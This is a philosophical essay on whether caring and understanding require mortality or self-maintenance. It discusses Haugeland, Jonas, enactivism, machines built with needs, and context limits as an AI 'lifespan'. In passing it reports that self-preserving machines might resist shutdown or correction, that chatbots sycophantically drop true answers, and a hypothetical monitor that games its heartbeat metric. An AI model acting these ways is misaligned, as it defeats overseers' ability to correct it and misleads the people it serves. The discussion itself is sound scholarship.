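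I would not base an argument about mortality on the essay experiments, whichever side it favoured. They compare people who have just written about death with people who have not, but both groups have known for years that they will die, so a few minutes of writing might add nothing to the effect of that knowledge. The failed replications therefore remove one piece of support for the psychological version but do not show that it is false.

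### Caring before understanding death

Small children come closer to providing the missing comparison because they don't yet have that knowledge, which is why Kolodny appeals to them. Besides their parents' attention, he mentions how intensely they care about controlling their surroundings and learning new skills.

Research on when children come to understand death suggests that they value people before they know that lives end. In *Children's Understanding of Death* (1984), Mark Speece and Sandor Brent reviewed studies of three ideas: that the dead cannot come back, that a dead body no longer does anything, and that everything alive will die. They found that most children in industrial societies understood all three between the ages of five and seven. Years before that, babies protest when a parent leaves the room.

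Young children's attachments are better evidence against the psychological version than the experiments are for it. If people formed attachments only because they knew their time was short, two-year-olds would have none. But Kolodny allows that caring may still require some awareness of scarcity, and a child who has to share her mother with a baby brother already has that awareness.

Defenders of the conceptual version can say that a toddler cares about her mother's attention without valuing it, since she has no view about whether it is worth having or whether her feelings are appropriate. Kolodny mentions both this reply and the opposite one, that small children understand more about death than they can say. The first reply is plausible for a baby, but less so for a four-year-old who complains that it's unfair her brother got a longer story. She thinks she has a reason to be upset, even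 though she may still believe that her dead grandfather will be back for her birthday.

Children are mortal, however, whether or not they know it. A toddler probably clings to her mother partly because, over many generations, small children who didn't cling were more likely to die. So mortality may help explain why she cares, even if awareness of it doesn't.

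## Why do some philosophers say that computers don't give a damn?

The American philosopher John Haugeland wrote in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He thought that a computer had nothing at stake and so couldn't understand even a funny story. A toddler who clings to her mother does have something at stake, even though she knows nothing about death. The programs of Haugeland's day followed rules that people had written, and they coped badly with ordinary English. Several philosophers and computer scientists now apply his remark to language models, which handle ordinary English very well.

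### What a reader brings to a story

Haugeland argued that to understand a text, a reader has to draw on some larger whole, not just add up the meanings of its words. He distinguished four kinds of holism, one for each such whole.

The holism of intentional interpretation concerns what makes behaviour count as chess, speech or anything else with a meaning. According to *Haugeland's understanding* (Lemelin, 2025), someone who claims that a strange box plays chess has to say what its outputs are, give a rule for reading them as chess moves, and let a sceptic play against it. The sceptic can't judge the outputs one at a time, because an output is a sensible queen move only if the earlier ones were the moves that led to that position.

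Common-sense holism concerns background knowledge. Haugeland's example is a person who left a raincoat in the bathtub "because it was still wet". Grammatically, "it" could refer to the bathtub, but readers know it refers to the coat because they know what people do with wet coats. Any other piece of everyday knowledge might matter in the next sentence.

In situation holism, the reader has to keep track of a whole state of affairs. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* quotes Haugeland's story of Khoja, who sees the moon in a well and tries to fish it out with a hook. The hook catches on a rock, then comes loose, and Khoja falls on his back. He sees the moon in the sky and is proud that he put it back. Each sentence is easy to understand, but the story makes sense only to a reader who grasps both what happened and what Khoja thinks happened.

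Existential holism is the kind of holism Haugeland thought computers lacked. The whole here is the reader's own life, which she cares about and which can go well or badly. His example is a story about a friend whose pet rat, frightened by a dog, ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans in public and pulled it out. The story is funny because she was embarrassed. German has several words for "sheepish", which suggest that a person is simple, stupid or bashful, and Haugeland thought a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating her embarrassment. He held that this takes a sense of oneself that can be "awkwardly compromised".

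These stories show that a reader must know what matters to the people in them. Haugeland's argument also requires that things matter to the reader. Ana has no children, yet she can follow another of his examples, Aesop's fable of a farmer who offers to make peace with the snake that killed his son. Haugeland could say that she has lost other things and understands the farmer's grief from her own. But someone who knew about grief only from other people's accounts might also follow the fable, unless grief has some feature that no account conveys.

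Haugeland requires a reader to be the kind of being to whom something matters, and in particular one that cares about who it is. The reader doesn't have to care about every text. Ana can translate a washing machine manual while thinking about lunch.

### Care in Heidegger's sense

Haugeland was a student of Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) drew on Heidegger to criticise the AI research of the time. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger uses "care" to mean the way people exist in time, rather than affection or worry. Care has three parts. People find themselves in circumstances they did not choose, they are absorbed in what they are doing now, mostly in the way others do it, and they act for the sake of what they might become. Ana grew up in a house full of books, works much as other translators work, and is trying to be someone who has done this poet justice. All three help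 explain why she is at her desk this afternoon.

Care in Heidegger's sense is broader than Ana's attachment to Ben or to her book. It is what allows anything to matter or fail to matter to her. Even a person's boredom with her work shows that she cares in this sense, whereas a calculator finds long division neither dull nor interesting.

Lemelin connects the three parts of care with the first three holisms, linking fixed rules with the present, common sense with the past, and following a situation with what the reader expects to happen. The match is loose, since the sceptic at the chessboard also has to remember earlier moves. Lemelin's main point is that only someone who is already concerned with who she is can read at all, so people do not have these three abilities first and then add a sense of self.

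In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), the philosopher B. Scot Rousse, who also studied with Dreyfus, describes care as a set of skills. These are the abilities to be struck by what matters, to put it into words, to take a stand on it, and to coordinate with others. Rousse thinks people can lose these skills by relying on machines that do everything for them. His account also makes it easier to imagine a machine with only some of these skills, which Lemelin's account rules out.

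### Keeping to a standard and giving it up

Haugeland said more about what caring involves in later essays. In *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*, he argued that assuming the mind consists entirely of the rational intellect distorts the importance of love, integrity and commitment. He thought that even science depends on commitment.

Suppose a biologist sterilises a flask and later finds living cells in it. Her field's standard for what is possible is that every cell comes from an earlier cell, so her two findings, that the flask was sterile and that it now contains cells, can't both be right. Without that standard, neither finding would give her a reason to doubt the other. York University's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* explains that, for Haugeland, such standards allow ordinary findings to "gang up" on a doubtful one and show that it is a mistake.

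But the standard has this effect only if someone insists on it. A biologist who didn't mind the contradiction could just record both results, while one who did would repeat the experiment and check the seal on the flask. If the conflict persists, she may eventually have to ask whether the standard itself is wrong. Haugeland's model was the scientist in one of Thomas Kuhn's scientific revolutions, who gives up the framework she was trained in because it no longer works. This is risky, because her understanding of herself as a scientist depends on that framework. Haugeland called it "living in a way that explicitly has everything at stake".

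Haugeland argued that a standard can bind people who are free to drop it, because that freedom is a burden. A person may give up a standard only if it keeps failing after she has honestly tried to make it work, not because it is inconvenient. Suppose Ana has held for thirty years that a good translation keeps every image in the original, but her translations are unreadable. She could blame her readers or quietly lower her standard. She would be taking responsibility in Haugeland's sense only if she kept trying to make the standard work while it might still be right, and openly gave it up if it wasn't.

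### Death, collapse or responsibility?

Haugeland's argument seems to tie understanding to finitude, but his readers disagree about which limit it requires. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) takes the limit to be literal death, arguing that people know things because they are aware that they will die, and that they try to get things right because mistakes can kill them. A computer doesn't care where its next hour of electricity will come from. Rousse's *Language, Technology, & Care* (2025) lists mortality, embodiment and a shared history among eight dimensions of giving a damn, and says that how things matter to people depends on their mortality.

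Lemelin explains that by "death" Haugeland meant that the norms and practices through which people make sense of things can fall apart, and with them people's sense of who they are. He was not referring to the end of an organism's life. His 1979 essay fits this reading, because in it life and death are among the things a being can care about once it cares about who it is, so they are not the source of its caring.

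On a third reading, the requirement is responsibility. In *Heidegger on Anxiety and Normative Practice*, Levine describes a prominent interpretation on which Heidegger's discussions of anxiety, death and conscience explain how people can both treat their community's norms as reasons and criticise them. Levine thinks this interpretation is incomplete, and adds that anxiety is an occasion for people to take responsibility for how they interpret the ways of living their community offers.

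| Reading | What must be possible | Could Ana meet it if she never died? |
|---|---|---|
| Literal death | Her life will end, and she knows it | No |
| Collapse of a way of life | Translation as she understands it could stop making sense, and she would no longer know who she was | Yes |
| Responsibility | She could find that she had been wrong, answer for it and change | Yes |

Collapse and responsibility can each occur without the other. A weaver whose trade disappears may lose her way of life without having had any standard to revise, and a biologist may be ready all her life to give up a standard that never fails. Neither condition limits how long a life can be. An undying Ana would probably see more ways of life collapse than a mortal does, because she would outlive so many of them. Hägglund and Haugeland both hold that people can be committed only to what can fail, but only Hägglund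 requires the committed person to have limited time.

### The argument returns with language models

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who wrote one of the best-known early programs for understanding English, applied Haugeland's remark to language models in "Machines of Caring Grace", a reply to Morozov's *The AI We Deserve* (2024). Morozov had complained that AI researchers reduced intelligence to solving problems and reaching goals, and hoped for technology that would leave room for curiosity and play. Winograd replied that playful machines would be no better than efficient ones if neither cared. He regards care as the foundation of human meaning, not as a kind of intelligence, and thinks language models have no more of it than the programs Haugeland criticised.

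Winograd compares AI to a bureaucracy in which a clerk says that she understands your concern but has to follow the rules. The clerk does understand it, and may well care about you, but her job doesn't let her act on it. So the comparison supports his claim that people should design systems that make room for human concern, but it doesn't show that a system without such room can't understand.

Brian Cantwell Smith developed the argument furthest. He dedicated *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to Haugeland (Krishnan, 2020). Smith distinguished reckoning, the calculation computers excel at, from judgment, which is deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026) that he held that a system can't even take something to be an object unless it can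 be right or wrong about the object and the difference matters to it. Mitchell agrees. In her view, chatbots can talk about their beliefs and desires but have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake.

Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's idea of judgment is highly idealised. It may be a fair standard for genuine intelligence, but it doesn't settle where people should use AI. Suppose a program finds more tumours than a conscientious but tired doctor. Patients may prefer the program, even if only the doctor cares whether she is right. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment, but his distinction between the two isn't enough to identify those situations.

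In *Who cares about a computation?* (Spivak, 2026), the mathematician David Spivak asks what care adds to computation. He points out that "computer" was once a job title, often held by women. Alan Turing described the steps such a worker carried out but left out her reason for doing the work. For Spivak, to care about something is to see a possibility for it and remain faithful to that possibility beyond any particular goal or measurement. He imagines a computer in charge of a patient and told that success means detecting a heartbeat. It could succeed by playing a recorded heartbeat while the patient died. Someone who cared about the patient would realise that the measurement had become meaningless and would run to the bedside.

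### Fluent readers with nothing at stake

Haugeland's claim that only a being that cares can read looks much less secure now than it did in 1979. Lemelin reports that ChatGPT correctly says the raincoat was wet, and that researchers have conceded defeat on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test made up of similarly ambiguous sentences. Lemelin accepts that language models appear to meet the conditions of the first three holisms. They can also explain why the story of the rat is funny. Haugeland's own test of understanding, quoted by Lancaster University, is whether a text enables a candidate to answer the questions that it would enable competent people to answer. A model that passes this test without caring about anything is a counterexample to his claim.

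Defenders can reject the test or say that the models do care. Lemelin rejects the test. He draws on the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who thinks that reason changes human perception throughout, rather than being added on top of animal perception. On Boyle's view, people and animals have different capacities that merely resemble each other. Lemelin says the same about people and language models, so he denies that both understand, however similar their answers are.

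This protects the claim but weakens the case for it. Haugeland's argument was persuasive partly because it explained why computers were bad at stories, a failure anyone could observe. If a model's answers can't count against Lemelin's version, they can't count for it either, so he has to rely entirely on his analysis of what understanding is. In 1985, Sloman argued in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* that even ordinary computers share many features of human understanding, and that arguing about whether they "really" understand is arguing about a definition. He thought only an ethical question would remain.

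Mitchell suggests another way to defend Haugeland. Language models learn from text by people who had already divided the world into objects and worked out what was worth saying about them. Those writers may have had the stakes that Haugeland thought essential. If so, a model can understand the story of the rat because many people have been embarrassed and written about it. But this defense gives up Haugeland's original claim, because a reader could then gain understanding from people who cared, even if she didn't care herself.

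The argument is stronger when it concerns what people do with language. Winograd and his colleague Fernando Flores held that language rests on commitment, as in requests and promises, and Rousse's slides describe a promise as a stake in a possible future. If Ben promises to check Ana's proofs and forgets, she can resent it, and he can be ashamed and make up for it. If a chatbot says it will check them and doesn't, she may be annoyed, but it is hard to see what she would resent. So a being without stakes might understand what a promise is but be unable to make one.

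### Would a persistent agent care?

A critic could reply that today's software agents already do much of what caring people do, such as working towards a goal for hours, trying something else when a plan fails, and checking the result. Rousse (2026), in *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, answers with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns everything it can into paperclips. The machine is extremely persistent, but it can't consider whether paperclips are worth making. Rousse argues that persistence concerns how to reach a goal, whereas caring also involves asking why one should pursue it.

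Spivak also grants that computers can pursue goals doggedly. The designer of his heartbeat monitor could forbid recordings, but there would always be some other way to satisfy the instructions while the patient died. A better design would treat every measurement as fallible evidence about the patient and look for more evidence when something seemed wrong. Spivak thinks programmers could in principle build this, but he doesn't know how to specify something that would make the system want the patient to be well, so that a decline bothered it and the easiest way to stop being bothered was to help.

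Even people don't fully meet this condition, since they leave bills unopened and take painkillers instead of going to the dentist. And because Spivak can't yet say what would satisfy it, he can't test whether an agent does. He relies on his experience with language models, which he says do poor work unless he keeps checking on them. That shows how competent they are, and better models could need less checking without caring any more. He also observes that an unfinished project keeps coming back to his mind, while the model returns to it only if he prompts it to.

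An operator could schedule the model to resume the project every morning. Spivak would presumably say that the care then belonged to the operator, who set the schedule. But if a goal that comes from outside can't be the system's own, then the toddler's attachment to her mother isn't her own either, because it came from evolution. Spivak allows for this when he writes that people, too, may only conduct care that something else produces, as a wire conducts current from a battery.

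### Lacking care now and lacking it for good

Haugeland wrote that machines "(at present)" lack any personality, which leaves open whether they always will. Later writers disagree about that. Lemelin calls the indifference of language models constitutive, meaning that it is part of what they are. Smith wrote in 2019 that no existing approach to AI, and none he could foresee, had begun to address what building judgment would involve, and Mitchell thinks that is still true. Spivak, however, bets that someone will eventually build "careputers". Epoché Magazine suggests that people might do so by selecting the better models in each generation, as breeders do with animals, though it does not think longer memories will be enough.

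Rousse asks whether anyone should try to build machines that care. He quotes his friend Blake Elias, who points out that such machines might not care about the same things as people, or about people at all.

Haugeland's account of commitment offers a way to look for progress. A system committed to getting things right would give up a claim when the evidence went against it, but not merely because someone disagreed. Winograd (2025), in *What's up with AI*, cites an October 2025 analysis that found AI models 50 per cent more sycophantic than people. Chatbots often changed their answers to match a user's views, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. By Haugeland's standard, a model that drops a true answer to please someone was never committed to it. But the analysis also found flattery in people, and developers can train models to keep their answers when users merely disagree. Lemelin would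 still deny that a model trained this way was committed to the truth, because nothing would collapse for it if it were wrong.

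## Must a being keep itself alive in order to care?

Some philosophers and biologists think things can matter to living beings, and not to computers, because living beings have to keep themselves going. A bacterium that swims away from its food may starve, while a language model that gives a wrong answer runs as well as before. On this view, things can matter to a living being whether or not it knows that it will die.

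### Existing by doing

The philosopher Hans Jonas set out this argument in a 1991 lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", which appeared in Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (2009). A stone lasts by being there, and it is the same stone as yesterday because it consists of the same particles. An organism constantly takes in matter, uses it and gets rid of it. If a biologist examined an animal twice, years apart, and found exactly the same particles in it, she would conclude that it had died soon after the first examination. Jonas had already described a living being's identity as "its own incessant production" in the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, and when that production stops, only the matter is left.

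An organism has needs because its activity depends on surroundings that may not sustain it. An atom has no needs, and would go on existing if everything around it vanished. Jonas thinks organisms affirm the worth of their own existence by holding on to it, and that a being can hold on only to what it could lose. He suggests that value may have entered an otherwise indifferent universe in this way, though he admits that this is speculation.

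Jonas's argument is similar to Hägglund's argument from loss, but it applies to all life. Jonas says that only human beings know they will die. A bacterium has no idea of death and never considers how to spend its time, yet food is good for it because it can starve. Small children who care about people before they understand death are therefore no problem for Jonas, since they have to eat and breathe whatever they know. But a bacterium doesn't treat anything as a reason, so it doesn't value its food in Scheffler's sense. Having to stay alive could be at most part of what caring requires.

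The argument requires only that an organism can die, not that it must. Jonas points out that "mortal" can mean able to die at any moment or bound to die eventually. He calls the first the burden of mortality and the second its blessing. Only the first gives an organism needs. If Ana's yearly risk of dying keeps halving, she will probably live forever, but she still has to eat to stay alive.

### Why sugar is good for a bacterium

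Jonas influenced the enactive approach, whose supporters think minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves. They call a system precarious if it will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. The approach began with Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, though Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) say later work has extended and perhaps departed from that theory.

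Thompson (2011) argues that self-production alone can't explain why more sugar is better than less for a bacterium. Bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of sugar because it is food for them. But a system that merely produces itself either continues or stops, and nothing makes one of its states better than another while it continues. Thompson therefore adds what Ezequiel Di Paolo calls adaptivity, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own self-production as conditions change. A bacterium does this when it registers how fast the sugar concentration is changing and turns accordingly.

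Critics doubt that even this amounts to value. *Living systems* describes a rival reading, on which living things have no goals and nothing is good or bad for them. On that reading, bacteria swim towards sugar because those that didn't died out, and "good for the bacterium" is only an observer's comment. The paper says enactive writers adopt an "existentialist attitude" because they start from people's experience of their own lives. Barrett also questions whether precariousness gives a system grounds to value itself. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting wax and drawing in air, but people don't think going out is bad for the flame.

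### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, distinguishes organisms from flames. Both last only as long as energy flows through them, but an organism uses the energy to build the structures that direct the flow. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, which fold into working shapes only in the regulated fluid inside the cell. The metabolism also makes the membrane that helps regulate this fluid. The cell has the goal of staying alive because its parts work together to keep it alive, not because anyone gave it that goal.

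Jaeger contrasts this with algorithms in three ways:

- **Goals.** An organism's goals come from its own organisation, whereas a programmer supplies an algorithm's goals, instructions and data.
- **Embodiment.** Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the proteins that read the genes are themselves products of genes.
- **World.** Organisms face ambiguous and often misleading information, whereas everything in an algorithm's world already has a definite form.

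He concludes that algorithms are tools for real agents and can't be agents themselves. He allows that a program could simulate self-production, but thinks it extremely unlikely that the simulation would be alive.

Jaeger's contrast between worlds is much less convincing now. He thought that algorithms couldn't deal with common-sense knowledge or ambiguity, but language models now handle sentences like the one about the wet raincoat. His point about goals, however, doesn't depend on how capable a system is. A program could be better than any person at finding tumours and still look for them only because someone set it to.

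An organism's own survival is not always its goal. Jaeger notes that some organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring or relatives, which biologists explain by the genes they share. So even if things first mattered to organisms because they had to keep themselves alive, that need doesn't determine what an animal will do for others.

### Building stakes into a machine

Some researchers want to give machines something like an organism's needs. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build machines that must regulate their own vulnerable bodies. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio and Rousse, develop the idea in reinforcement learning terms in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They offer a framework for future research and report no experiment of their own.

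One proposal begins with an agent that is part of its environment, so that events can change its sensors, its means of acting and the policy it uses to choose actions. When a program learns a video game, by contrast, events in the game usually can't damage its ability to see the screen. The proposal then adds terminal states, in which the agent's parts no longer work and no outside reset restores them. The end of an ordinary training episode isn't terminal in this sense, because the program starts again afterwards.

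Their other terms build on this one. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge for each step along a straight aisle.

| Term | Meaning | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | A state the agent can do nothing to leave | Its battery is empty and nobody will recharge it |
| Integrity | The ability to stay out of terminal states | It loses this when it is ten steps from the charger with nine units left |
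| Health | The likelihood of keeping its integrity over a given period | It has a 95 per cent chance of getting through the month |
| Vulnerability | How far changes to its parts make a terminal state more likely | A scratched camera makes it more likely to miss the charger |
| Empowerment | How much its actions can influence future states | With more charge, it can reach more places |

In information theory, if chance plays no part, an agent's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes it can bring about within a given time. With three units of charge, the robot can end up at any of seven positions, which gives log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. With one unit it can reach three positions, which gives about 1.6 bits. With none it can only stay where it is, which gives log₂ 1, or 0 bits. So an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to recharge long before it stops working.

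Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent would come to look after others, because others affect what it can do. Suppose the robot can reach eight places alone, but thirty-two if a second robot holds a heavy door for it. If the second robot breaks down, the first robot's empowerment falls from 5 bits to 3, so it has a reason to repair the second. Christov-Moore and colleagues add that an agent inside the world has no fixed boundary, and may come to treat whatever reliably coordinates with it as part of itself, and so look after that too.

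### Looking after oneself and looking after others

If someone fits a doorstop, however, the robot loses its reason to repair the other robot. Ana keeps visiting Ben in his last illness even though he can no longer do anything for her. The argument about boundaries has the same difficulty, since a dying friend is less reliable and less able to coordinate than a healthy one. By that criterion, Ben would become less a part of Ana when he needed her most. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that agents who gain options by restricting others often harm their own prospects, but "often" allows for cases in which selfishness pays.

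The best evidence comes from simulations that separate an agent's own needs from its concern for another's. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents to keep their energy up. In the simplest simulation, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner who has none. Either agent can be full or hungry, and a full agent that doesn't eat has a one in ten chance of becoming hungry at each step.

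The agent's "drive", which it learns to reduce, is 0.05 when it is full and 3.00 when it is hungry. Suppose it is full and its partner is hungry. If it eats, it stays full. If it passes the food, its own expected drive rises by a tenth of the difference, or about 0.29. Agents that counted only their own hunger didn't learn to share, even when they could observe the partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. Feeding a hungry partner now reduced the expected total by about 1.18, which is half of the partner's fall in drive (1.47) minus the agent's own expected rise (0.29), and the agents learned to share.

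The result held when the agent had to fetch and carry the food, and when it had to infer its partner's state from the partner's outward expression. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner, about 2,150 when its drive included the partner's, and between 2,600 and 2,800 when both were true.

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these results in support of their view, but the results count against the idea that having needs leads to care. Yoshida and Man had to write the partner's hunger into the agent's drive. Agents without this addition didn't learn to share, even though the simulation ended for both agents if the partner went hungry for too long. However, the simulation then restarted, so the agents never faced a terminal state in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense. They also learned to reduce their hunger, which is different from seeking empowerment. Both differences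 weaken the evidence.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern with a program simple enough to inspect at every step. In the corridor version, the agent fetched food for its partner only if the two were coupled, so that the partner's need raised its own. When living and moving used more energy, the agent did not help at any coupling strength Sanyal tried. Sanyal concedes that the uncoupled agent couldn't have helped, because its partner's state could not affect its choices. Sanyal makes no claim about empathy.

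Sanyal also gave the coupled agent a wrong signal about its partner's energy, and it stopped helping. Misleading information can stop a caring person from helping too, but Ana would want to know she had been misled, because she cares about Ben and not only about her own distress on his behalf. If she could take a pill that stopped her worrying about him, she would have a reason to refuse it. The coupled agent's drive gives it no reason to prefer feeding its partner to losing the signal.

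A drive to persist could also make a machine dangerous. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be a greater danger, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares people's priorities. It may share their need to survive, but that need could also put it in conflict with people when both cannot survive.

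### Is a built-in need only another reward?

Rewarding an agent for keeping a variable called "energy" high may only give it one more score to maximise. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to avoid this by making the variable affect how well the system works. They trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and let those digits change its learning rate, which is how much the network changes after each example. A digit of five or more could raise the rate, and a lower digit could reduce it. At intervals, the program used recent examples to test whether the new rate would make the network more accurate, and accepted or rejected the digit accordingly.

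They then kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that pictures of nines might count as zeros. With no swaps, a network with a fixed rate was slightly more accurate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving.

Man and colleagues deny that they merely added a reward, and write that the aim "is simply to keep playing the game". A bad learning rate makes their network worse at recognising digits, which in turn affects how well it can regulate the rate. This differs from a score, which can fall without impairing the system that earns it.

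Their experiment is weaker evidence that the network was in any danger. In their published algorithm, the change in learning rate depends on the label the network gives a digit, whether or not that label is right, so a misread digit has the effect the program predicted. They also didn't compare their method with standard methods that adjust learning rates automatically. Their results show that a network benefits from adjusting its rate in a changing environment, which an engineer could achieve without appealing to need.

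In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) offers a better test of whether a need is real. A language model can ignore or contradict a sentence saying its battery is low, but an empty battery stops it whatever the text says. For Zare, a system has stakes of its own if a variable, such as computing time or damage to a sensor, affects its ability to continue, and if the system monitors that variable and reorganises its attention and actions in response. Zare suggests comparing an agent whose budget really runs out with one that has only read that its budget will run out.

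Self-regulation answers the complaint that an artificial need is only a description. But a phone also monitors its battery, dims its screen when the charge is low and shuts down when it reaches zero, and few people would say that it cares. Zare could reply that self-regulation is only one condition for lasting emotional dispositions, which also require a remembered history and a sense of self that ties it together. Zare also says that a self-preserving system can be dangerous, and that real stakes don't make its values good.

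Jonas would say that the phone lacks feeling, which he regards as the first condition for anything to be worthwhile. He thought feeling arose only in organisms, perhaps faintly even in the earliest cells. His argument therefore depends less on self-maintenance than it first appears to. Suppose surgeons gradually replaced Ana's body with parts that never wore out and needed no food, and she still laughed at Ben's jokes and missed him when he was away. Jonas could doubt that she would feel anything, but that doubt would rest on a conjecture about what produces feeling. If she did feel these things, she wouldn't need to keep herself alive to care about him.

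Ana's new body would protect her from starvation, but she might still have to keep other things going. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) considers whether habits could have a self-sustaining identity beyond that of the organism. Like such a habit, Ana's life as a translator is precarious, because it lasts only as long as she keeps translating. She could neglect her work until she was no longer a translator. Haugeland's account of commitment concerns ways of life that can fall apart like this.

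## Do limited context, compute and deployment amount to a lifespan for an AI system?

A language model doesn't have to keep itself going, because its operator pays for the electricity and repairs the machines. But it faces limits that look a little like the end of a life. An agent can fill its context window or use up its token budget, training episodes end, and developers retire old models.

The arguments about mortality suggest four tests for these endings. Ferrero would ask whether the ending forces choices that close off other choices, and Hägglund would ask whether the loss is final. Scheffler writes about the end of a person's own life, so the third test is whether the system itself ends or only a task. Williams thought death bad for people who still have categorical desires, so the fourth test is whether the system has aims that the ending would defeat. Ana's death passes all four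 tests if she has too little time for everything she wants to do.

### A full context window

According to Anthropic's guide *Context windows*, its newest Claude models can take in a million tokens and its others 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a limit of 1,050,000 for that model, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the same limit for the version OpenAI released in November 2026. The instructions, the user's messages, any documents and the model's own output all count toward this limit.

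When the context window is full, the model stops, even in the middle of a reply. Some chat programs avoid this by dropping the oldest messages. The weights are unaffected, and the operator still has the text.

Models become less accurate as the text in their context window grows, which engineers call context rot, so the usable window is often smaller than the official one. Most Claude models also receive no count of the room they have left, since Anthropic supplies one automatically only to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Scheffler thinks people set priorities partly because they know their time is short, but a model without a count could at best estimate how much room it had left.

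A long task can exceed a model's context window. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people, and has found a steady exponential increase. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks in its tests that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

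### Three jobs in one window

Suppose Ana gives three jobs to an agent with a 200,000-token context window. Checking her translation against the original takes 90,000 tokens, compiling a glossary takes 80,000, and summarising earlier translations takes 70,000. Together they take 240,000.

| Jobs done | Tokens used | Tokens left | Job given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and glossary | 170,000 | 30,000 | Summary, which needs 70,000 |
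| Check and summary | 160,000 | 40,000 | Glossary, which needs 80,000 |
| Glossary and summary | 150,000 | 50,000 | Check, which needs 90,000 |

The agent can finish any two jobs but not all three. If the check is worth 9 to Ana, the glossary 6 and the summary 5, it should do the check and the glossary, at an opportunity cost of 5 for the summary. If context rot made its work unreliable beyond 160,000 tokens, it should do the summary instead of the glossary. Either way, the limit forces it to rank the jobs, as Scheffler says limited time forces people to rank what they could do.

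Ana can remove the conflict by starting a fresh instance and assigning it the summary. The new instance has an empty context window, so it finishes with 130,000 tokens to spare. She pays for 70,000 more tokens but doesn't have to give up a job. If the summary depended on something the first instance had found, she would have to pass that on to the new one.

Compaction works too. After the check and the glossary, the agent has just enough room to write a 20,000-token summary of its work. It then replaces the 170,000-token record with that summary and does the third job with 110,000 tokens left over, but it loses most of the detail of the first two jobs. The window therefore forces a real choice only on an agent that cannot get past it.

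### What compaction loses

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents such as OpenAI's Codex compact their context. When the text reaches a threshold, for instance 95 per cent of the allowed window, the agent asks the model to summarise it. From then on, the model works from the summary and whatever comes after it. The agent usually keeps the full record in storage but doesn't summarise it again for every question, because that would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that doing so for a record of 800,000 tokens with Claude Fable 5 would cost about $13 and take more than 26 minutes per question.

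The agent also has to write its summary before it knows what anyone will ask next. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this task is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory, in which one person sends a single message to another, who must use it to answer a question the sender hasn't seen. For some questions, no short message is enough. For example, if a user might ask whether a project contains any package from a list of insecure ones, and the answer must always be right, the summary needs about as much space as the project's full list of packages.

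They also tested Anthropic's compaction service on a list of 15,000 items, telling it that they would use the result only to check whether particular items had been on the list. The model working from the result did about as well as guessing. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure built for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space. Long lists of unrelated items are probably among the hardest things to summarise in prose, so the service may do better at keeping an agent's goals and decisions.

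Losses can also accumulate, because each new summary builds on the last. If a detail had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each compaction, it would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

People mostly forget little by little, and a smell or an old photograph can bring back something that seemed lost. Compaction happens all at once, and nothing will remind the model of a detail missing from the summary unless that detail turns up again in the text. Unlike human memory, however, the stored record is exact. An agent that can search its record is like Ana with a complete diary, most of which she has forgotten. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares such stores to a shopping list, which lets people recognise things instead of having to recall them.

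A person doesn't die when she forgets last year's drafts, and compaction, which replaces an AI system's earlier context with a summary, resembles this kind of forgetting more than death. A fresh instance without a summary is more like someone with severe amnesia, because it has the skills and general knowledge in the weights but no trace of the earlier work.

### An exhausted budget

If Ana gives the agent a total budget of 200,000 tokens, starting a fresh instance doesn't help, because its tokens come out of the same budget. Compaction makes things worse, because writing the summary uses tokens and leaves only 10,000. So a total budget can force a choice that a context window doesn't, though Ana can raise the budget to 240,000.

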